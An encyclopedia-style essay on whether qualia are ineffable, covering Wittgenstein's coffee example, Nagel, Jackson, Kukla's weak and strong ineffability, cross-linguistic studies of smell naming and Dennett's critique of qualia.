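# The Ineffability of Qualia: A Limit on Description or a Confusion of Terms

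## The claim that experience cannot be put into words

In the philosophy of mind, the ineffability of qualia is the claim that words cannot convey how an experience feels to the person who has it. The usual examples are the taste of coffee, the look of red and the sting of a cut. Many people find the claim obvious, but philosophers disagree about what it means, and some have used it to argue that the mind is not physical.

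The coffee example comes from section 610 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). "Describe the aroma of coffee! Why can't it be done?" he wrote, and then asked whether people lack the words, and what the missing words would be for. Most attempts describe the smell as roasted, bitter, warm, or a bit like cocoa or burnt toast. Each description is fair, but several also fit a pan of toasted nuts, and none seems likely to convey the smell to someone who has never smelled coffee.

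Professionals do not agree much more than other people on how to describe a smell. In *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*, Croijmans and Majid (2016) had 63 Dutch speakers smell five coffees and describe each as precisely as possible. Twenty were baristas, roasters or other coffee professionals, 22 were wine experts and 21 had no special training. Agreement was scored from 0, if no two people gave the same first answer, to 1, if everybody did. Coffee experts scored 0.04 on the smell of coffee and the other two groups 0.03, which is no real difference. Training did change how the coffee experts described flavour. They mentioned chocolate, berries or herbs and gave each coffee a different profile, while the novices mostly called all five bitter or sour.

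Not everyone finds smells hard to name. Croijmans and Majid cite earlier work showing that speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers on the Malay Peninsula, name smells as easily as colours. But even if all speakers agree on a word for a smell, it may convey nothing to a hearer who has never encountered that smell.

Wittgenstein questioned the idea that words are missing. He quoted the psychologist William James, "We lack the words", and asked why, in that case, people do not introduce new ones. A coffee company could easily coin a word for the smell of coffee, and its customers would learn it by sniffing. But English already has an expression for it, "the smell of coffee", so people who feel that they have failed to describe the smell must be missing something other than a name. Perhaps they are missing a description that would, by itself, acquaint someone who had never smelled coffee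 with the smell. Wittgenstein also asked where anyone got the idea that such a description must be possible, and whether his readers had ever felt the lack of one.

### The basic terms

An experience here means a state that feels a certain way to the person in it. Michael Tye's examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Qualia* are running one's fingers over sandpaper, smelling a skunk, feeling a sharp pain in a finger, and becoming extremely angry.

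Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences at all. A smoke alarm detects smoke, but nobody supposes that it smells anything, as a cook would. The term separates feeling from processing information, and also from being awake, since a sleeper who dreams has experiences too. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, gave the standard formula that a creature is conscious when there is something it is like to be that creature. The philosopher Ned Block contrasts phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness, which covers whatever a person can reason with, act on or report. As *From structure to experience* recounts, Block holds that people feel more than they can access, which would mean that they cannot put some of what they feel into words. Researchers still dispute whether either kind of consciousness actually occurs without the other.

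A quale (plural qualia) is a felt quality of an experience. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, gave the example of a glass of milk at sunset. The way the milk looks to the drinker at that moment is one quale, and the way it tastes is another. Tye remarks that qualia in this broad sense are hard to deny. Some philosophers define the word more narrowly. In the narrowest use Tye lists, qualia are ineffable by definition, so the definition alone would settle whether anyone can describe them.

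Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. For a physicalist, a headache is a process in the body, just as lightning is an electrical discharge, and the ache is not something additional to that process.

The explanatory gap is the apparent failure of physical facts to explain why an experience feels as it does. Suppose a doctor can trace the signals from a burnt finger to the brain and name every cell that fires. It still seems fair to ask why that activity hurts rather than tickles. Joseph Levine, the philosopher who named the gap, says that physicalist theories leave experience out "in the epistemological sense" (quoted in Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023, *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*), meaning that they fail to explain it but are not necessarily false.

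The explanatory gap is different from ineffability, though the two are easily confused. Sailors could describe the tides in detail long before anyone could explain them, so people can describe something they can't yet explain. Still, belief in one encourages belief in the other. Ji and colleagues count ineffability among the things that make people believe in the gap, since a person who cannot describe the smell of coffee will hardly expect a brain scan to explain it.

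### Three diagnoses

Most writers accept that people fall short when they try to describe coffee. They part company over the reason.

Some hold that description falls short because certain facts about experience cannot be described. Nagel is the best-known defender of this view. He began with the idea that there can be facts for which nobody has the concepts. Nagel wrote that infinite numbers would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before the mathematician Georg Cantor could discover them in the nineteenth century. He thought there may also be facts that humans could never grasp, however long the species lasted, because human minds cannot form the concepts. Reflection on what it is like to be a bat led him to conclude that some facts do not consist in the truth of propositions "expressible in a human language".

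Nagel's claim is limited to what human languages can express about the experience of creatures very different from the speaker. He explicitly set aside the idea that each person's experience is inaccessible to everyone else, and he thought that one person can often take up another's point of view. Two coffee drinkers might therefore understand each other's experience of coffee well enough.

*Inner privacy of conscious experiences and quantum information* (2020) goes further and claims that no two people can tell each other what their experiences are like, though they can communicate some regularities in them. It argues that if a speaker could explain in words exactly what colour she sees, she could cure colour-blind people by talking to them, which nobody can do. That observation is true, but the inference rests on the large assumption that conveying a colour means making the hearer see it.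 We don't apply this standard to other descriptions, since an account of a fever can be good without making the reader feverish.

Other philosophers think the problem is badly stated. Wittgenstein's questions already suggest this view. In section 609, just before the passage on coffee, he called the description of an atmosphere "a special application of language, for special purposes". People describe the smell of coffee every day for particular purposes, such as telling a buyer whether the beans are fresh or a cook what the coffee will do to a cake. Anyone who complains that the description is still missing needs to explain what it would be for. Hacker, a leading interpreter of Wittgenstein, similarly writes in *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?* that the appearance of mystery "is the product of conceptual confusion". He holds that once someone has said which experience they had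 and how they felt in having it, no further "qualitative character" remains to be described. Dennett thinks the everyday notion behind the word "qualia" is so confused that it is better to declare that there are none. Both trace the puzzle to bad concepts, but Hacker wants to return to ordinary talk of feelings, while Dennett thinks that ordinary talk is part of the trouble.

A third group of writers accepts that there is a limit but explains it by people's small vocabularies, the detail their memories lose, and the limited capacity of their brains. Ji and colleagues give the most detailed version. They measure the richness of an experience by the amount of information in the conscious state, and its ineffability by the amount lost in later processing. At first, a very large number of nerve cells are active at once, each at its own level. The activity then drifts towards one of a limited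 set of stable patterns, as balls starting from many points on a hillside roll into the same few hollows. Memory stores the pattern without the starting point. A word then labels the pattern, so two experiences that differed at the start can end up with the same word.

*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) roughly estimates how much information is lost when people describe what they see. The optic nerve carries tens of millions of bits per second, while conscious report conveys a few hundred at most, so tens of thousands of bits arrive for every one a person can report. The word "red", for example, is only a few speech sounds. According to the paper, the sense of ineffability is the discomfort people feel when they badly want others to understand them and notice how much their words leave out.

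The philosopher Zoltán Jakab, whose view Metzinger and Walde summarise, also sees an ordinary limit but explains it differently. He thinks sensations can't be put into words because they contain too little to describe. On his view, a sentence can describe a scene because the parts of both are related in matching ways. A plain sensation has no such inner structure for a sentence to match. Coffee makes it hard to choose between the two accounts. Its aroma has more than 800 volatile components, which seems far too much to put into words, yet the drinker usually experiences it as one smell with no obvious parts.

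A person can accept more than one of these diagnoses. Nagel could accept everything Ji and colleagues say about memory and still insist that there are facts no improvement in memory would help anyone state. Hacker could agree that Dutch has few words for smells. Ji and colleagues allow that their model may not settle every question about the explanatory gap. The disagreement is over whether anything about experience remains impossible to describe after allowing for ordinary limits, such as those of memory and vocabulary.

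### The general argument from ineffability

The answer matters because of an argument that runs from coffee cups to the nature of the mind. In its general form it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Experience has features that no description conveys.
2. Physical science is description.
3. Therefore physical science leaves something out.

The claim that experience cannot be put into words becomes an argument against physicalism if one adds that, if everything is physical, a finished physical science would leave nothing out. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) argued that nothing "of a physical sort" that anyone could tell you captures the smell of a rose, and that physicalism is therefore false. He called this a perfectly good argument and supported it with the story of Mary, a scientist who learns all the physical facts about colour in a black-and-white room. He later changed his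 mind, writing in *Postscript on Qualia* that, despite appearances, the redness of red things can in principle be deduced from enough physical information about the world. His 1982 premise was weaker than the general claim, because it ruled out only physical descriptions and left open whether another kind might capture the smell.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the diagnosis. If some facts about experience are beyond description, the premise is true and the physicalist has to dispute another part of the argument. If the terms are confused, the premise has no clear meaning, so no conclusion can be drawn from it. If the limit is one of vocabulary, memory or brain design, the premise is true only of the descriptions that people can manage, and the conclusion is about human abilities.

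Several words in the argument could have more than one meaning. "No" might rule out only the descriptions available in present-day English, or those in every human language, or every description that any being could ever give. "Features" is also unclear. Experiences have many features that are easy to describe, such as lasting ten minutes or making a person sleepy, so the premise must concern some special kind, and anyone making the argument has to say which.

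"Description" might mean only a sentence in general terms, or it might also include a comparison ("like cocoa, but sharper"), a diagram, or holding out a cup and saying "this". "Conveys" is more ambiguous still. A speaker could convey the smell of coffee by saying something true only of it, by enabling the hearer to recognise it later, by enabling the hearer to imagine it, or by causing the hearer to smell it. The colour-blindness argument assumes the last of these meanings. People often use "know" or "understand" instead, as when they say that nobody can know the smell of coffee from a book, but those verbs are no clearer.

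The second premise looks safer, but "physical science" could mean today's physics or some finished future science, and "is description" could mean that science describes only certain aspects of things. The philosopher David Chalmers relies on this last reading when he argues that physics tells us only about structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how they change, and that no amount of either adds up to a feeling. Mindt (2021), in *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal*, objects that Chalmers's idea of structure is too narrow because it covers only what Mindt calls extrinsic structure, and that a wider idea might bring experience within reach of science.

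The phrase "leaves something out" is also unclear, since it could mean leaving out information or leaving out a fact. *The Knowledge Argument against Physicalism*, an MIT OpenCourseWare teaching handout on Jackson, states physicalism both as the view that all information is physical information and as the view that all facts are physical facts. These are not obviously the same. A lost walker who finds the "you are here" arrow on a map gets information that the rest of the map did not give her, even though no street was missing from it.

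## What "ineffable" can mean

The claim that no description conveys the smell of coffee could be about descriptions in English, descriptions in any possible language, or descriptions given to someone who has never smelled coffee. A good dictionary would settle the first claim but not the other two.

### Weak and strong ineffability

Something is weakly ineffable if a given language, at a given time, has no expression for it. In *Ineffability and Philosophy*, André Kukla (2005) gives the example of a simplified language of arithmetic that has names for the numbers and an equals sign but no plus sign, so nobody can state in it that two plus two equals four. Real languages have gaps too. In *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, Levinson and Majid (2014) cite a report that Pirahã, an Amazonian language, has no words for numbers or colours, which would leave its speakers with no way to say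 "seven red tins".

Something is strongly ineffable if no language, actual or possible, could express it. Kukla distinguishes three kinds of possible language: those that humans could use, those that some creature allowed by the laws of nature could use, and those that need only be free of contradiction. If a fact took an infinitely long sentence to state, no natural creature could state it, but a logically possible language might still contain the sentence.

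To draw conclusions about the nature of the mind from ineffability, an argument needs more than the weak kind. The lack of a word for a smell is no reason to think that the smell is not physical.

Strong ineffability is much harder to establish. We can show that English lacks a way of saying something if bilingual speakers repeatedly fail to translate a foreign sentence into it. But this method starts with a sentence in some human language, so it can't reveal a fact that no human language expresses. Kukla imagines visitors from Pluto who master our languages and report that some of their sentences have no equivalent in any of them. If the best human minds then spent centuries failing to learn Plutonian, people would have fair grounds for believing in facts beyond human language. Even this would not show that a fact was beyond every natural creature, because we could only collect reports from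 a biased sample, the species able to talk to us. Kukla therefore thinks it rational to believe in weak ineffability but calls the grades beyond human limits "merely speculative possibilities" (quoted in Sharfstein's 2006 review of *Ineffability and Philosophy*).

### Coding, conveying and picking out

Levinson and Majid also distinguish several things a speaker might achieve with words. A sensation is codable in a language if the language has an expression that is true just when the sensation is present, as "This is blue" is for blue. A sensation is either codable or not, and which it is depends on the conventions of the language. If Ann's favourite smell happens to be coffee, "Ann's favourite smell is in the room" will be true whenever the room smells of coffee, but the sentence doesn't mean that the room smells of coffee.

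Conveyability is the degree to which a speaker can get a hearer to grasp something by any use of words, including comparisons. It depends on the hearer. Kukla warns against counting every way of getting an idea into someone's head, since a slap or brain surgery might also do that. Handing someone a cup of coffee would acquaint them with the smell, but it wouldn't show what language can convey.

Psychologists have added two measures. In 1954 Roger Brown and Eric Lenneberg studied how efficiently people code colours, based on whether they name a colour briefly, quickly and consistently with one another. They found that agreement between speakers mattered most. Ten years later, Lantz and Stefflre measured the accuracy of communication by having one person describe a colour and another try to pick it out of an array.

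The same sensation can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. According to Levinson and Majid, Yélî Dnye, the language of Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, has no clear colour terms beyond white, red and black. A speaker can still convey blue by saying that a thing's surface looks like the shallow sea over sand, but the hearer has to guess how shallow the sea is, and whether the speaker means colour at all or perhaps texture. Blue is therefore conveyable in Yélî Dnye, with some risk of misunderstanding, but not codable. Such comparisons are also an inefficient way of coding blue, because different speakers improvise different ones. The sea comparison might still be accurate enough for a hearer choosing between a blue cloth and a red one, though probably not for one choosing among four blues. Blue is not strongly ineffable, since English has a word for it. If the islanders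 adopted the phrase about the sea as their fixed expression for blue, it would become codable in Yélî Dnye too.

Smells in English are harder to classify. "Stinky" and "fragrant" mostly express whether the speaker likes a smell, and "lilac" names a plant. Levinson and Majid conclude that English arguably has no words for the precise qualities of smells. But they note that "lilac odour" can mean either any smell that comes from lilacs or any smell like that of lilacs. On the second reading, English does have an expression that is true exactly when the smell is present, though it is a phrase, like "the smell of coffee", rather than a dedicated word.

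English speakers are nevertheless bad at producing such phrases. *Is That "Mr." or "Ms." Lemon?* (2022) reports that people typically name about half of the household smells they are given unaided, and do much better when they can choose from a list. Part of their trouble, then, is finding a word they already know. Even the right word can fail to convey the experience. As Sharfstein points out, "I'm eating a mango" means little to someone who has never eaten one and can only compare it with other fruit. He thinks words are partly inadequate for any experience that speaker and hearer do not share.

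Friedrich Nietzsche observed that no two leaves are quite alike, so the word "leaf" omits whatever makes each one unique. No ordinary English word codes the exact look of a particular leaf, and a botanist's description of it would be long and still incomplete. Yet "the one with a hole near the stem" may be enough to pick it out of a hundred without error. English speakers could also make the look codable by agreeing to call it "alba". "This looks alba" would then be true of anything with exactly that look, but someone unfamiliar with that look would learn nothing from the sentence.

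Codability is therefore cheap, and people who feel they have failed to describe coffee are usually worried about conveyability.

### The case against strong ineffability

Several thinkers have denied that anything is strongly ineffable. The philosopher John Searle defended the principle of expressibility, which holds that whatever a person can mean can be said. He granted that a particular language might be too poor to say it, but wrote in 1969 that "there are no barriers in principle to enriching it" (quoted in Levinson and Majid). The logician Alfred Tarski had earlier stressed that a natural language is never finished, since nobody has laid down which words its speakers may add. Together these ideas support the argument that when a language has no expression for something, its speakers can introduce one, so no gap has to be permanent.

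Kukla replies that the growth of language changes the question without settling it. One can take a snapshot of the expressions English has today, and another after each addition. The question is then whether every fact can be expressed in some snapshot that speakers could reach from the present one. Endless growth alone does not guarantee this, just as the even numbers go on forever without including seven.

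Tarski was inclined to think that people can say in ordinary speech anything they can say in any other language. This view also leaves open the possibility that some facts can't be expressed in any language.

Levinson and Majid raise a more practical difficulty. A community can share a word only if all its members can learn it, and to do so they need some access to what it stands for, or enough other words and facts to work that out. If a sensation were open to only one person, that person could invent a word for it, but nobody else could learn the word. Philosophers disagree about whether any sensation is private in that sense, so this reply shows only that the principle of expressibility relies on an assumption about how people learn words.

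For the smell of coffee, though, the main weakness of Searle's principle is that it covers only what speakers can say. A drinker who says "it has that smell" may have said exactly what she meant, but a hearer who has never smelled coffee won't learn from this what it smells like. Even if Searle is right that she can always say what she means, it may still be impossible to convey the smell to that hearer.

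The best-known positive argument for strong ineffability starts from Nietzsche's example of a leaf. If a leaf has infinitely many properties, no finite set of concepts will exhaust them, and something about the leaf will always remain unsaid. Kukla objects that nobody has shown that a leaf has infinitely many properties rather than a very large finite number. Kukla also argues that even if nobody could state everything about a leaf, each thing about it might still be statable, just as a reader without time to read every book in a library can still read any one of them.

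Kukla closes the second gap by treating the whole truth about the leaf as one enormous fact. The argument is stronger for numbers, because Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of rules can specify all the truths of arithmetic. Perhaps, then, no natural creature could express the whole truth about numbers. That would be a real case of strong ineffability, but it would not support the claim about coffee. There is too much to say about arithmetic, whereas the coffee drinker complains of being unable to say one particular thing.

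### How speakers of different languages name sensations

Psychologists and linguists used to suppose that people everywhere find sights and sounds easier to describe than smells and tastes. Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, tested this with 313 speakers of 20 languages, including three unrelated sign languages. Field researchers showed people 80 colour chips and 20 pictures of shapes, played them 20 sounds, and had them feel 10 textures, taste five substances and smell a standard scratch-and-sniff set. They asked what colour, shape, sound and so on each one was, and collected 44,091 descriptions.

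The researchers measured codability by agreement, with an index that ecologists use for species diversity. The index is the chance that two answers picked at random will match. If N answers include n₁ of one kind, n₂ of another and so on, it is the sum of each n(n − 1), divided by N(N − 1). If six people out of ten call a chip "red" and four call it "pink", the index is (30 + 12)/90, or about 0.47.

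The supposed order of the senses was sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. The 20 languages had 13 different rankings, none of which matched this order exactly, though English came closest. Malay speakers agreed most about shapes and least about smells, while speakers of Umpila, an Australian language, did the reverse. Speakers of Farsi and of Lao agreed completely on how to name each taste, whereas users of British Sign Language struggled with tastes.

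Smell did score low in most communities. The average was 0.31 for hunter-gatherers and 0.10 for everyone else, which suggests that way of life can make a difference, though the Umpila were the only hunter-gatherers among the twenty communities. For sound, communities with specialist musicians averaged 0.27 and those without averaged 0.11. These findings fit the idea that people develop words for what they care about, but with so few communities it is hard to separate one cultural influence from another.

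The index also ignores fine distinctions. When someone described a chip as "light moss green", the researchers counted the answer as "green". High agreement about colour therefore means that people shared a broad category, but it does not show whether their words could distinguish similar greens.

The Jahai have about a dozen words for kinds of smell. One covers petrol, smoke and bat droppings. Another covers crushed head lice and squirrel blood, a smell the Jahai believe attracts tigers. In *Odors are expressible in language*, Majid and Burenhult (2014) asked ten Jahai men and ten American men of similar age to name 12 smells and 80 colours.

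The Americans agreed far less about smells than about colours. Their descriptions averaged 66 letters for a smell and 14 for a colour, and one man eventually described cinnamon by naming a brand of chewing gum. The Jahai used about five letters for either and agreed as much about smells as about colours. They used general terms like "musty", rather than naming a source, 99 per cent of the time. The smells, which included chocolate and paint thinner, were familiar to the Americans but not to the Jahai, which should have favoured the Americans. However, the Jahai's agreement was similar for smells and colours partly because they agreed less about colours than the Americans did.

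A larger experiment, reported in *Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures* (Majid, Burenhult and colleagues, 2018), gave a similar result. Thirty Jahai and 30 Dutch speakers smelled 37 substances, each made of a single kind of molecule. The Jahai took about two seconds to answer and gave 22 different responses in all. The Dutch took more than 13 seconds and gave 707, including "house that isn't aired". The Jahai again agreed with each other more. This time the researchers had picked smells to suit the Jahai vocabulary, but the earlier set had favoured the non-Jahai speakers, so the choice of smells is unlikely to explain both results.

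The researchers also filmed people's faces during the first two seconds. Six of the 11 facial movements they tracked, including a lowered brow and a wrinkled nose, tended to occur with the same smells in both groups. The correlations were modest, at most about 0.5, but they suggest that the two groups first reacted in partly similar ways to smells they later described very differently.

Like the Jahai, the Maniq of southern Thailand are hunter-gatherers whose language has a rich vocabulary of smell. Wnuk and Majid (2014), in *Revisiting the limits of language*, describe this vocabulary and take it as evidence against the idea that smell and language are only weakly linked in all humans.

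These results bear on weak ineffability and on efficient coding. They refute the claim that people in general cannot find common words for smells, but they do not show how accurately a listener could use those words. The Jahai in the larger experiment used 19 general smell terms for 37 substances, so a listener could not have identified which of the 37 the speaker had smelled from a single term. All the speakers could smell, and they had learned their words among people who were smelling things. A newcomer with no sense of smell might learn from the Jahai which foods are safe and which animals attract tigers, but the experiments give no reason to think the newcomer would learn what any of these things smell like.

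### Jakab's stricter test

Metzinger and Walde report Jakab's definition in *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia*. An experience is ineffable if no description of it would, once understood, cause someone who has never had the experience to have it. The taste of coffee clearly meets this definition, since understanding a description of the taste doesn't make anyone experience it.

The test looks unfair for the same reason as the argument about curing colour-blind people by talking to them: both expect a description to produce the thing it describes. A description of digestion can't digest food, but nobody concludes from this that digestion is ineffable.

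The best answer is that descriptions of experiences sometimes do produce experiences. A person who has never seen a blue triangle, but who knows the colour and the shape, can picture one on request. Jakab (2000), in *Ineffability of qualia*, holds that imagination can build complex experiences from descriptions. He argues that a description cannot call up a simple experience to which the hearer has not already attached a word. No description of digestion produces digestion, whereas some descriptions of experiences produce the experience and others do not. It is reasonable to ask what makes the difference, and Jakab's explanation is that simple experiences lack inner structure.

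This answer succeeds only if picturing a blue triangle counts as the same type of experience as seeing one. If it doesn't, the description of the triangle fails too, and the comparison with digestion stands. If it does, whether a description succeeds depends partly on how well people can imagine things, and not only on the words. Majid, Burenhult and colleagues cite a survey in which people tried to imagine onions frying in a pan. Only 3 per cent said they could not see the onions, but 57 per cent said they could not smell them. Most of the respondents had presumably smelled fried onions many times and would have recognised the smell at once. Jakab's definition covers only people who have never had the experience, so it does not count this as a failure of description. Still, the survey shows that words can fail to bring up a smell even when the hearer knows which smell they describe.

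Jakab's test is therefore a fair way to find out whether words can substitute for an experience that the hearer lacks, but it can't show that a description has left out a fact. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* claims that no external representation can fully reproduce the richness of raw experience. Even if this is true, it would not show that such a representation leaves out a fact, just as a map can show every hill without reproducing the hills themselves.

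### Does calling something ineffable describe it?

According to an old objection, the idea of ineffability defeats itself, because calling the smell of coffee indescribable already describes it. The philosopher William Alston pressed this point against religious writers who said that nothing could be said of God, and Kukla agrees with him that nothing is completely indescribable. A person can also say that the smell of coffee is pleasant, fills a kitchen, and fades by noon.

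The objection works only against the extreme claim that nothing at all can be said. The philosopher A. W. Moore drew the relevant distinction in discussing people who claim to have insights they cannot put into words. Anyone can say that such a person has an insight, when it came and how it changed her life. "What cannot be put into words is what they know", he wrote. Similarly, one can say a good deal about the smell of coffee and still hold that there is some fact about it that no sentence states. Saying that there is such a fact is different from stating it, just as mathematicians can sometimes prove that a number with a certain property exists without being able to say which number it is.

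Kukla considers a cleverer version of the objection. Suppose that a woman has exactly one insight that she cannot express. Other people can still say "her insight is true", and their sentence will be true exactly when the insight is, so they seem to have expressed the inexpressible. Kukla tests this on a speaker of a version of English without colour words, who has a wordless insight that snow is white. "Her insight is true" is then true, but it does not mean that snow is white. If her insight had been that grass is green, the same sentence would have been true because grass is green. The label "her insight" identifies a fact through the person who has grasped it, so a hearer can understand the label without learning what the fact is.

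The charge of self-refutation therefore fails, but avoiding it requires a further explanation. A person can say that the smell of coffee is hard to describe without believing in any special fact, but anyone who says that a fact about the smell can never be stated has to explain why we should think there is such a fact, beyond everything people can say about the smell. The usual explanation is that the fact concerns a quale.

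## Whether "qualia" names anything definite

Anyone who says that the indescribable fact about coffee concerns a quale needs to explain what a quale is. Some philosophers think that a moment's attention to a cup of coffee proves that qualia exist, while others attend to the same cup and find none. Crane (2000), in *The origins of qualia*, asks how people can disagree so much about something obvious. Part of the answer is that the meaning of "qualia" has changed.

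### From Peirce to the present

"Quale" is Latin for "of what kind", and it entered English in the nineteenth century. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used it very broadly. He thought that every combination of sensations had its own quale, and that there was also "a peculiar quale to every day and every week". Keeley, who has written a history of the concept, finds that the word appeared regularly in philosophy and psychology from the 1870s onwards, in varied senses. William James meant little more by it than a sensation.

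The technical sense comes from C. I. Lewis's *Mind and the World Order* (1929). Lewis separated the given, which is what experience presents to the mind, from the interpretation the mind adds. If a woman takes a rumble first for thunder and then for a lorry, on Lewis's view her interpretation changes but the loudness stays the same. Qualia were the recognisable characters of the given, such as a particular redness or loudness, which could recur in later experiences. They were not the colours of things, since the same blue can produce many colour qualia in different conditions.

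Lewis thought that qualia were in a sense ineffable. Describing the given means categorizing it, which is a way of interpreting it, so a speaker can only say when a quale occurs and how it relates to others. He also denied that people have knowledge of their qualia, because he held that knowledge always goes beyond what is given at the moment. Lewis gave the word "qualia" its technical sense, so someone who says today that she knows her own qualia better than anything else is contradicting the philosopher whose term she is using.

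Many of Lewis's contemporaries took the given to be a sense-datum, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as a private, picture-like image in the mind of someone looking at, say, an apple. Qualia were properties of this image. Later philosophers mostly stopped believing in such images but kept the word "qualia". According to Crane, they still thought qualia could not belong to the apple, partly because the look of red seems simple while the surface properties that cause it are complicated. Without the inner image, they could attach qualia only to the experience itself. In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl linked qualia to the question of how the mind relates to the body. Unlike Lewis, he held that people know qualia by direct acquaintance.

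Crane doubts that it is obvious that qualia are properties of experiences. At first sight, someone who learns what retsina tastes like learns something about the wine. "How it tastes to her" could mean either her state when she drinks it or what the wine appears to be like. Crane complains that Dennett blurs the two.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four senses of "qualia", including the broad one. In Lewis's sense, qualia are properties of sense-data. In another, which may now be the most common, they are features that an experience has in itself, apart from anything it represents, and that alone determine how it feels. In the narrowest sense, qualia are by definition ineffable and non-physical, and the person who has them cannot be wrong about them. A philosopher can consistently accept qualia in the broad sense and reject them in the other three. Crane thinks people disagree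 about whether qualia obviously exist because those who find them undeniable usually have the broad sense in mind, while those who deny them have a more demanding one.

### Dennett's four properties

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett attacked a demanding sense that he thought lay behind all the others. According to the tradition he describes, qualia have four properties:

- They are ineffable, so nobody can tell another person exactly how something tastes or looks to them.
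- They are intrinsic, meaning that a quale is what it is regardless of its relations to anything else, including its owner's reactions to it.
- They are private, so no test from outside can compare one person's qualia with another's.
- They are directly apprehensible, so their owner is aware of them without having to work anything out.

de Léon (1997), in *The Qualities of Qualia*, which defends the tradition, sums them up as properties "you can have for yourself, but can't talk about in public". Dennett notes that the tradition uses intrinsicness to explain ineffability. If a quale is simple and has no parts, a speaker has nothing to get hold of in describing it.

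Dennett thinks people arrive at this idea by a series of natural steps. He dislikes cauliflower, sees someone else eating it with relish, and supposes that it must taste different to them. He considers that supposition harmless, but thinks it is a mistake to assume that one could strip away the relish, the memories and everything the eater is inclined to say or do, and be left with the taste itself. Dennett also imagines a machine that analyses wine and describes it more reliably than human tasters can. Anyone who feels that such a machine, however accurate, could not experience the taste of the wine believes in qualia in the sense he is attacking.

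Dennett accepts that people have conscious experiences and that experiences have properties, but he denies that any of these properties are special in the four ways. He compares "qualia" to *élan vital*, the special force that people once thought made living things alive. A biologist could use that name for DNA, but it would be foolish because the name is associated with a discredited theory. He thinks that refining the technical definitions of "qualia" is no better, because the word would still suggest the confused everyday idea. He wants anyone who uses the word to show first that they are not making a mistake.

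### Two operations and two coffee tasters

Suppose a woman wakes to find that grass looks red and the sky yellow, though nobody else notices a change. She will probably conclude that her colour qualia have changed. The story is a one-person version of John Locke's speculation that two people might see colours differently while using the same words for them. It seems to improve on Locke's version because she can make the comparison herself.

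Dennett replies that a malicious surgeon could have produced her surprise in two ways. One operation crosses the signals early on, perhaps in the optic nerve, so that grass now gives her a different sensation. The other alters only the links through which she compares today's colours with remembered ones, so that grass gives her the same sensation as before, but it no longer matches her memory of grass. She would be equally astonished in either case, and by introspection alone she could not tell whether her own qualia had changed, just as she could not tell whether someone else's had.

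Dennett's other main case concerns Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn, two coffee tasters at Maxwell House whose job is to keep the flavour constant from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they arrived, and neither likes it now. Chase says that it tastes just as it did six years ago, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says that his standards haven't changed and he would still love the old taste, but that something has gone wrong with his taste buds or his nerves, so the coffee no longer tastes as it used to.

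Each man may be right about himself. But Chase's coffee quale may have changed too slowly for him to notice, or Sanborn may be misremembering the old taste, just as people who revisit their first classroom are surprised by how small the desks are. Both the taste and the standards may also have shifted a little in either man.

Dennett allows that tests could help. If Chase cannot match coffees in blind tastings a few minutes apart, his claim about a taste from six years ago deserves little trust. A fault early in the pathway from Sanborn's tongue would support his account. But a taster's behaviour always reflects both how the coffee tastes and how he reacts to the taste, so the tests will not separate the two when both have changed slightly.

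Chase then tells his wife that the taste is the same and only his attitude has changed. "Once you add the dislike you change the experience!" she answers. An experienced beer drinker might agree with her, saying that if beer still tasted as it did at the first sip, he would never have gone on drinking it. On this view, people who "acquire the taste" come to experience a different taste that they enjoy.

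If Chase's wife is right, a taste depends partly on the drinker's reactions to it, so it is not intrinsic. Otherwise, Chase must be able to separate the taste from his dislike of it, and he finds nothing in his experience that lets him do so. Dennett imagines a pill that makes cauliflower delightful while leaving its taste unchanged, and suspects that this description contradicts itself. He asks readers whether their concept of a taste included the reaction all along. If the answer isn't obvious, he thinks, the everyday notion never settled the question.

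### The argument and its missing step

Dennett says that he is offering stories to shift people's intuitions, because rigorous arguments need better-defined materials. Even so, his case has roughly this shape:

1. If there are qualia, there is a fact about whether Chase's coffee quale has changed or only his reaction to it.
2. Chase cannot settle this by introspection.
3. Intuitions about the case do not settle it either.
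4. Therefore the notion of a quale fixes nothing, and the word refers to nothing.

De Léon objects that the conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. Either Chase's quale changed or something else about him did, whether or not he can tell which. Similarly, a particular Roman cook either ate something on her tenth birthday or ate nothing, though nobody can now find out what she ate. De Léon suspects Dennett of relying on verificationism, the doctrine that a claim has meaning only if evidence could in some way settle it. He replies that this is a doctrine about knowledge and a poor guide to what exists.

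Dennett anticipated the objection that there must be a right answer, and replied with an experiment that psychologists have repeated since the 1890s. People who wear spectacles that turn everything upside down adapt remarkably well within days. Has the scene in their minds turned the right way up again, or have they adjusted everything else to an upside-down scene? Dennett sees no reason why either answer must be correct. In his view, a person's visual field is upside down or the right way up only in relation to how the person is disposed to react to it.

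The critique *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* (1997) offers another explanation for why fully adapted wearers might refuse to answer. The brain may have built the new scene from such different materials that they cannot compare it with the old one. In any case, the spectacles show at most that some questions about experience may have no answer, and the question about Chase's coffee may still have one.

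The argument is more persuasive as a point about meaning. If a choir has replaced all its singers over forty years, someone who wonders whether it is still the same choir is not missing a hidden fact, because people have never agreed on what "the same choir" requires. Chase may be in a similar position when he hesitates over whether his dislike is part of the taste. This version does not need verificationism, but it proves less. The choir exists even though nobody can say exactly when it became a different one, so tastes might exist too. But intrinsic qualia, unlike choirs, are supposed to be what they are regardless of anyone's conventions. The argument therefore counts against the traditional notion of qualia but not against a looser notion of tastes.

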